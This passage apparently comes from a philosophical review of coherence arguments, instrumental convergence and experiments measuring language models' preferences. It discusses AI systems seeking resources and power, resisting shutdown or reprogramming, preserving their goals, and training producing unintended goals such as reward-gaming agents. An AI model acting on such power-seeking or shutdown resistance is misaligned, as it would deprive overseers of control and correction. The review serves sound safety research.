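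Grace offers some hypotheses she finds plausible about how coherence leads to goals. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably end up pricing it at twelve as it becomes more coherent, rather than wanting a particular sequence of trades or wanting to ride a dolphin. A more coherent agent will also waste less, just as a company gets more done under one chief executive than when it rotates through three with different priorities. So an agent that becomes more coherent usually gets better at bringing about what it already wanted, and rarely turns into something like the twitching robot.

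But if reform changes agents only a little, the result depends heavily on where they started. An assistant that usually follows its instructions but sometimes breaks them to get a better result could remove the conflict by always following instructions or by always putting results first. Either change would make it more coherent, but only the second would make it more goal-directed in the sense that worries people. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that humans still violate independence in Allais's puzzle, even though this pressure could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years.

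### Where the first goals come from

Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post that he accepts the argument for an agent that already cares about something reasonably simple. His objection was to inferring that a system cares about something because it is very intelligent. It seemed unclear to him whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything, or a superintelligent expert system would. He and Grace largely agreed in the end. Pressure toward coherence may turn an agent that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them, but it probably doesn't affect a system with no goals.

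Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had a more basic complaint, which was that the argument didn't explain what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but her suggestion for what might count as one is a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances. That describes behavior, so Shah's objection applies again.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character with no points left dies, and someone could prove theorems about why having more points is better. But a surgeon trying to design the artificial liver with the most health points would be confused. Another commenter replied that a number like this would be very useful to a doctor deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but he thinks designing an AI is more like designing the liver.

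*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, presents formal measures of goal-directedness as an answer to people who think goals are only a matter of interpretation. But someone still has to supply the candidate utility functions, so the measures don't give Ngo what he asked for. Jeffrey's theory helps a little more, because a violation of averaging is an internal conflict we can describe without mentioning behavior. But the theory doesn't identify which states of a neural network, if any, are preferences between propositions.

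In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tries to connect coherence and goals without looking inside the agent. He expects that most systems we can best predict by modeling them as maximizers will seek computing power and try to survive, because we would do so if we had their goals.

He applies this even to the twitching robot's utility function. Suppose we had that function only as an enormously detailed description of a world, with no mention of how the robot twitches. Anyone trying to make the description true would want more computing power, a better model of the world, and protection against being turned off. The robot needs none of these, because its wiring already produces the right twitches. The same utility function leads to resource-seeking only in a system that has to work out what to do, so predicting resource-seeking requires assuming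 that the system plans. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than us will be best modeled as maximizers or something close, but he leaves the argument for another post.

### Welcoming resources and pursuing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes Omohundro's predictions about the chess robot in his thesis of *instrumental convergence*. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and survival, because these help with a wide range of goals. Jeffrey's theory lets us check how much of this convergence comes from coherence and how much from the agents' goals.

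Suppose an agent values only a goal G, such as "this disease is cured", so that V is 1 if G is true and 0 if it is false. The desirability V(X) of any proposition X is then the probability of G given X. Let R be "I gain resources", with P(G given R) = 0.6 and P(G given not R) = 0.3. Then V(R) = 0.6 and V(not R) = 0.3, so the agent would welcome gaining resources.

Another agent might value only "I followed my instructions", again with V = 1 if this is true and 0 if it is false. If it is equally likely to follow them whether or not it gains resources, V(R) and V(not R) are equal. If that likelihood is 90%, both are 0.9. The two agents differ only in what they value. Both obey the desirability rule, so pressure toward coherence wouldn't turn either into the other.

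Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. On a simple probabilistic account, R promotes G because G is more likely with R than without it. But an agent can welcome resources without trying to get them. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt leads the agent's operators to switch it off, which rules out G:

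| Proposition | Probability | P(G given this) |
|---|---|---|
| I try, and gain resources | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| I try, and fail | 0.1 | 0 |
| I don't try, but gain resources anyway | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| I don't try, and gain nothing | 0.6 | 0.35 |

These numbers still give V(R) = 0.6 and V(not R) = 0.3. However, V(try) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, while V(don't try) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.41. The agent would be glad to have resources but won't try to get them. With the other conditional probabilities unchanged, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were at least about 69%.

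Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to Bostrom's inference on similar grounds. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection, and observe that a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

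### Goals drawn at random

Some writers try to avoid assuming what an AI values by asking which actions would serve most possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He assigns each possible world a random value, independently of the others and without favoring any world in advance. In a one-off choice, Sia is then equally likely to prefer act A to act B or B to A.

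Biases appear when there are more options. If the values follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of their values, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less likely to be the highest. In one illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.

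Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of many later prizes, she will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be her favorite. This tendency can work against her survival. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Gallow shows that, all else equal, a Sia who sticks to her plans is much more likely to play, since playing can lead to more choices.

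The remaining bias is toward keeping her desires. If changing them would make her choose prize *a*, keeping them lets her choose between *a* and *b*. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the usual explanation, that a rational agent must preserve its goals to achieve them. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. This argument seems less convincing when the change comes after the decision. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, still wants to win while it decides whether to let engineers reprogram it tomorrow.

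Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea of convergence. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, although he is skeptical of the sure-loss argument for that assumption. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may accept some risk to reach it.

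Real options are rarely so easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes chooses the first position, because it is certain to get one of them there but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome chooses the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

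This matters less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney expects most maximizers to be tempted by such power unless they would lose a lot by seeking it or their prospects are already good. In the resources example, once G is 99% likely, more power can raise its probability by at most 0.01.

Thorstad examines an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. They assign rewards to the states and consider every way of rearranging those rewards. In most of these arrangements, some state in a room has a higher reward than the shutdown state, so the agent avoids shutdown.

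But suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland. If we reply that the states in Dreamland are too similar to count separately, we give up predicting behavior by counting states.

The same problem affects Gallow's bias against chance, and it gets worse in Jeffrey's setting. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, and act B leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for A and about 0.71 for B, so Sia favors A. If a finer distinction splits A's world into four equally likely ones, each with its own random value, A's measure falls to 0.5 and Sia favors B. Gallow assumes a finite list of worlds, which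 fixes how many there are. In Jeffrey's atomless algebra we can always split again, so "a randomly chosen goal" has no definite meaning until someone picks a division.

We could divide the possibilities using the distinctions the agent draws, but that assumes something about the agent. The inclusion result is more robust because it doesn't depend on counting. If one position offers everything that another does without added drawbacks, its best option is at least as good as the other's, however we divide the possibilities.

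### Goals that come from training

The goals that matter for an AI system are those its training could easily have produced, because its goals are not drawn at random. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with those two values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed in this sense, but developers usually make it so by training it to follow instructions and by rewarding answers that people like. This supports the argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, which Shah set aside in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed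 behavior*. But the definition is broad, and a system whose only preference is to be polite could meet it.

Training can also produce goals that nobody wanted. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but thinks none comes close to the kind that would make an agent disempower humanity. He also thinks systems that understand morality are less prone to them. As evidence, he reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It doesn't show what a system cares about or how it behaves when it has real opportunities.

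If training shapes goals, developers might also use it to remove dangerous ones. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent has a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late. Thornley argues that under further plausible conditions it will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to change when shutdown happens.

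Suppose an agent makes $2 if its users shut it down early and $6 if they shut it down late, and each is equally likely. For $1 it can raise the chance of late shutdown to 90%. An agent that maximizes expected money pays, because it then expects 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $5 = $4.60, more than the $4 it would expect otherwise. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Paying would leave it $1 poorer whether shutdown is early or late, so it refuses. It can still pursue money effectively given either shutdown time. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that in unfamiliar test environments, agents trained with a method based on this proposal were significantly less likely to pay to influence when shutdown happened.

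So designers may be able to train agents that are competent but don't resist shutdown, though ordinary training may not produce them. According to Levine, a theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

### What changes when preferences hold between propositions

Replacing outcomes with propositions seems to weaken the argument about AI in some ways and sharpen it in others. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can value "I followed my instructions" as easily as "this disease is cured", so coherence alone gives no reason to expect the agent to care about results. But theories with outcomes also allow an agent to value its own acts, if the outcomes record what it did. Gallow includes Sia's acts in the worlds she evaluates, and as a result, when she chooses between three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.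 Jeffrey's theory mainly makes it harder to overlook values about the agent's own acts.

Tarsney agrees that if an agent has preferences about its own acts, we can't predict with certainty that it will seek power. But he suspects that such preferences needn't change whether power-seeking is more likely than not, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. This assumption is reasonable for an unknown agent, but much less so for one trained to ask permission.

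Values about acts aren't automatically safe, either. Resources were irrelevant to the instruction-follower only because we assumed its instructions didn't depend on them. If its instruction is "cure this disease", following it means bringing about G, and the agent will rank R just as the first agent does. An agent that values following as many instructions as possible has a reason to stay switched on. So this point weakens step four considerably for agents that care about procedures, but not for agents whose values about acts amount to caring about results.

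The non-uniqueness in Bolker's theorem weakens the argument much less. We can multiply the odds of G by four throughout without changing the first agent's ranking. V(R) rises from 0.6 to 0.86, V(not R) from 0.3 to 0.63, the value of trying from 0.3 to 0.63, and the value of not trying from 0.41 to 0.74. We therefore can't infer from the agent's preferences how much it thinks resources would help. But we can still infer what someone worried about its behavior needs to know, which is that it would welcome resources and won't try to get them.

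The difference between good news and good effects could matter more. Suppose the chance of a cure depends only on the economy. It is 0.7 in a boom and 0.2 otherwise, and a boom has probability 0.5. The agent gains resources with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 otherwise. P(G given R) is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and P(G given not R) is 0.3, as before, but the resources have no effect on the cure. If the agent could borrow money, and borrowing were no evidence about the economy, borrowing and not borrowing would both have value 0.45.

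So we can't predict that an agent will seek power just because it would be glad to hear it had gained power. Most of this problem disappears if we look at how the agent ranks its own acts. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both be indifferent about the loan, though they would still disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem.

An agent doesn't need preferences over complete worlds to have a goal. The agent in the resources example ranked a handful of propositions, and nobody had to list everything else that might be true. This answers critics who say that no real system could have a utility function over whole worlds, and it makes step three easier to apply to real machines. But it also takes some support away from step four, because most attempts to support that step by counting possible goals need a list of worlds, or at least an agreed way to divide the possibilities.

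Ordinary concepts can also serve as goals. Grace expects AI systems that have anything like preferences to start out caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points and clicks. On Demski's view of value, such a system doesn't have to translate "money" into particle positions to want it. This view makes goal-directed AI more plausible and removes one reason to think a trained system couldn't have a stable goal. But "permission", "honesty" and "my instructions" are ordinary concepts too, so the view makes the harmless agents equally plausible.

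The objection from computability is also weaker after Demski's button example, since a critic can't dismiss an AI's goal just because no program computes a matching utility function on worlds. But pursuing the goal may still take a lot of computation. Levine considers this a serious drawback of the classical picture, in which agents must update their beliefs exactly and choose among exponentially many trajectories. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent with goal G still has to estimate the probability of G given each of its options. Rough estimates will sometimes conflict, and the pressure that Grace describes can correct only the conflicts that the agent, its designers or its competitors can find.

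## Preferences measured in language models

The fruit trader's purchases couldn't show how she would take the news that her aunt had left her a house, but researchers can ask a language model about such news directly. They give it two sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and have it pick one. Because neither sentence describes a complete world, the model is comparing propositions in Jeffrey's sense, though the researchers usually call them outcomes.

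### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 such sentences and asked language models to choose between pairs of them. The main text counts 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists 33. The researchers presented the sentences as observations about the world, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. This question is close to Joyce's reading of preference, on which an agent prefers the proposition it would rather learn is true. The answers don't show what the model would do if it could bring about either state.

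They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options. They then assumed that the utility of each sentence varies randomly around an average, following a normal distribution. If x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles also became rarer, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

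Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. But a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It picked the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" expresses indifference, and they count it as a 50–50 choice, which improves the fit of their utilities. An agent with a gap could answer the same way. Adding a dollar to one option, as with the Fabergé egg, could separate the two cases, although a model might ignore so small a sum.

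### How close the lotteries come to a test of averaging

Ranking 500 sentences transitively is a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. For a gamble such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, they compared the utility fitted to the gamble with the expected utility of its prizes. The average difference was smaller for larger models.

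They found the same trend for sentences that don't state probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the expected utility of wins by individual candidates. Across models, the size of the error correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

This comparison is nearly a test of the desirability rule. "A Democrat wins" is true if one of the Democratic candidates wins, and only one can win, so its desirability should be the average of the desirabilities of each candidate winning, weighted by probability. But Mazeika and colleagues don't explain where they got the probabilities. If they asked the model for them separately, the comparison tests the whole rule, provided the list includes every Democrat with a real chance. If they chose the probabilities to fit the utilities, it tests much less, because with two candidates,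 for example, some probabilities will fit whenever the utility of "A Democrat wins" lies between the two candidates' utilities.

The average error also doesn't show whether averaging holds. If wins by the two candidates have utilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and a win by the party has 0.55, the error is at most 0.15, but averaging is violated. If the candidates are equally likely to win and have utilities of 1 and −1, a party utility of 0.5 satisfies averaging despite an error of 0.5. The fitted scale also comes from how reliably a model picks one sentence over another, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require that reliability to match differences in desirability. Averaging concerns only the ranking, so researchers could test it directly by counting how often "A or B" ranks between A and B. The published result makes averaging more plausible for large models but doesn't test it.

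Another experiment tested whether desirabilities depend on beliefs as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with two starting situations and two possible endings, where each start had different chances of leading to each ending. In larger models, the utilities of the starts were closer to what the endings and their probabilities would predict. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So, at least in their answers, the models seem to value some situations for what usually follows from them.

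### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabeled the options. They therefore took the utilities seriously even when the results were disturbing, such as their calculation that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

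*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

This counts against a strong preference for some nationalities, but it is weaker evidence against the rest of *Utility Engineering*, because Khan and colleagues didn't retest the cycles or the lotteries. They also averaged ratings rather than calculating rates of exchange between lives. GPT-4o may have learned in training to answer that all lives count equally, and Mazeika and colleagues had already suggested that the model might deny the preference if asked directly. We would need to observe what the model does to find out which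 answer, if either, guides its behavior.

Khan and colleagues found that formatting affected the answers of all five models they tested: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They gave the models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries. In a second task, the models compared job applicants' cover letters. Some of the results changed substantially when the models had to give reasons before the rating.

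Newer work finds similar problems. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the scores a model gives to each possible answer, which avoids the randomness of sampling, and still finds that preferences depend on how the options are presented. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should make up the difference when they exchange one for the other. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result mainly shows a problem with using them as advisers.

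### Slightly better versions of the same thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used sentences from *Utility Engineering* itself to challenge the claim that models have coherent preferences. They kept 100 sentences and wrote six variations of each, three less attractive and three more attractive. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed sentences, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better version over a given fixed sentence at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

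Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed this test. But when Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare two versions of the same sentence directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model may choose the fifth version over the fourth, the fourth over some other sentence, and that other sentence over the fifth, which is a cycle.

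This is compatible with finding cycles in less than 1% of random triples. Most random triples contain sentences that differ a lot in appeal, whereas neighboring versions in a series are close. A series also has six steps and fails if any one goes the wrong way. If the steps were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that each step was right about 92% of the time.

A model can also pass the test if the improvements have no effect on its choices, because its choice rate then never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of series with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58.0%. A version of GLM-4.5 with only the initial stage of training passed just 10.1% of the time, although 87.4% of its series had such a trend. The reversals are evidence of inconsistency, but the pass rate is a poor way to rank models.

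Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from scale. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, the topics on which people disagree most in the training texts. A model that learned from many authors may have picked up several incompatible rankings.

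### Choices that the model has to carry out

All the experiments described so far concern models' statements. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a recent move toward "revealed" preferences, which researchers infer from choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that telling a model it controls a runaway trolley still gives it only a hypothetical choice. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

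One experiment used 900 pairs of Quora-style questions for each model, and another used 720 pairs of professional tasks from the GDPval collection. A third offered a shorter or longer version of the same job. At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome.

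On the Quora questions, cycles were less common in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models habitually pick the first option, which complicates this result because that habit alone can produce cycles. When the models with the strongest habits were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions but only −0.25 for the professional tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in because they consider cycles incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same habit as a way to express indifference. How the habit is treated matters a lot for the claim that coherence grows with capability, since some of the trend may only show that more capable models pay more attention to the options.

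This design shows what a model is disposed to choose, which is closer to Bales's reading of preference. But each choice is a single step between two tasks the model would do itself, so we don't learn how it ranks anything it can't choose. A stable pattern of choices also needn't come from a goal. For example, models nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when free to write anything. They might want to write such texts, or a habit of producing them might also lead them to pick those questions.

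### Whether fitted utilities cause behavior

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the utilities they fitted to models' choices have a role inside the models. They trained probes to predict these utilities from a model's internal activity, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, and the open questions test what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it would actually do.

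Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models compared a piece produced for a high-ranked outcome with one produced for a low-ranked outcome and judged which was better, without knowing which outcome went with which piece.

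Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference:

| Comparison | Share of pairs won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to work hard or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the appeal to work hard improved the result in 25. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect the improvement.

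In theory, the value of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference in desirability between winning and losing. A model that doubted the sponsor existed, or thought effort wouldn't affect the result, would have little reason to try harder whatever its preferences. A low-ranked outcome may also still be good, since three of the four areas were about saving lives. Preferences could therefore still affect other kinds of behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, earlier work by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Still, a utility function can predict nearly all of a model's stated choices and have no detectable effect on its work.

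*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in strategic games. In separate preference tests, models seemed more concerned about other players and the environment than their play suggested. The paper points out that agents with the same priorities can act differently because they differ in how they plan or how consistently they choose, so the gap needn't mean that the models misreported what they value.

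A model's answers about itself may also contain little information specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used such answers to predict how models behaved in other tests. On its measure of accuracy, a model's own answers scored 0.24 at predicting its behavior, while other models' answers about *themselves* scored 0.35. Asking a model about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself. A stated preference could therefore predict a model's behavior because the preference is typical of AI systems, even if the model has no special access to its own preferences.

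### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from behavior instead. They ask whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

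Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

In the coding experiments, a program either passes or fails each test. Suppose a model's programs pass one test 80% of the time. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it is 0 if the programs never pass. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass if the model tried again.

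Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts again had less consistent errors, with almost the same accuracy. Length may not be the cause, because an attempt may be longer when something has already gone wrong. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced inconsistency in most models.

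Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster with size.

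Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion calls for some caution because higher error-incoherence on the coding measure can be a sign of progress. A weak model that fails a hard test every time has an error-incoherence of 0%, while a better model that passes it half the time has 50%. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had well-specified correct results. They expect that if developers trained a system toward the wrong objective, the bias from that mistake would dominate as the system became more capable.

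Inconsistent errors also aren't the same as inconsistent preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two options may choose differently each time without violating any of Bolker's conditions. A model that always misremembers the same date is making a consistent error, but it has no goal in doing so. The results bear more directly on step four, because a system that produces a different outcome on each attempt isn't reliably bringing about any one state of the world. For example, Omohundro expected capable systems to resist shutdown, but Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to the same question about being disconnected.

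### A test of averaging and action together

A more direct test of Jeffrey's theory would give a model the job of booking carriers for the merchant. Researchers would ask it to rank "the shipment arrives on Monday", "the shipment arrives on Tuesday" and "the shipment arrives on Monday or Tuesday". If it prefers Monday to Tuesday, it should rank the disjunction between them. However, "or" can sound like an offer to choose, as in "you receive a car or $3,000", and a model that read it that way could reasonably rank the disjunction level with the better option. The prompt should therefore specify that one of the two will happen and that the model can't choose which.

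Researchers would also ask the model how likely each day is. Suppose the model is indifferent between Monday and Tuesday, prefers both to Friday, and rates Monday as more likely than Tuesday. It should then prefer "Monday or Friday" to "Tuesday or Friday", by the same reasoning as in the impartiality test. This check uses only rankings, so it doesn't depend on how researchers fit the utilities. They would also vary the order and format and allow "no preference", as Khan and colleagues did, to see whether the rankings stay the same.

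The model would then book a long series of real or realistically simulated shipments, choosing among carriers that offer different chances of each arrival day. Its rankings and probabilities should predict which carriers it picks, including in situations the researchers hadn't asked about. They should also predict its picks better than another model's answers do, since otherwise they might only describe how AI systems usually behave.

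Mazeika and colleagues nearly ran the first part of this test using sentences about elections, but they reported average errors and didn't say where the probabilities came from. Zhou and Ackerman ran a version of the second part, using rankings of single outcomes without disjunctions. Neither study both checked averaging and then used the same rankings to predict what a model did as an agent.
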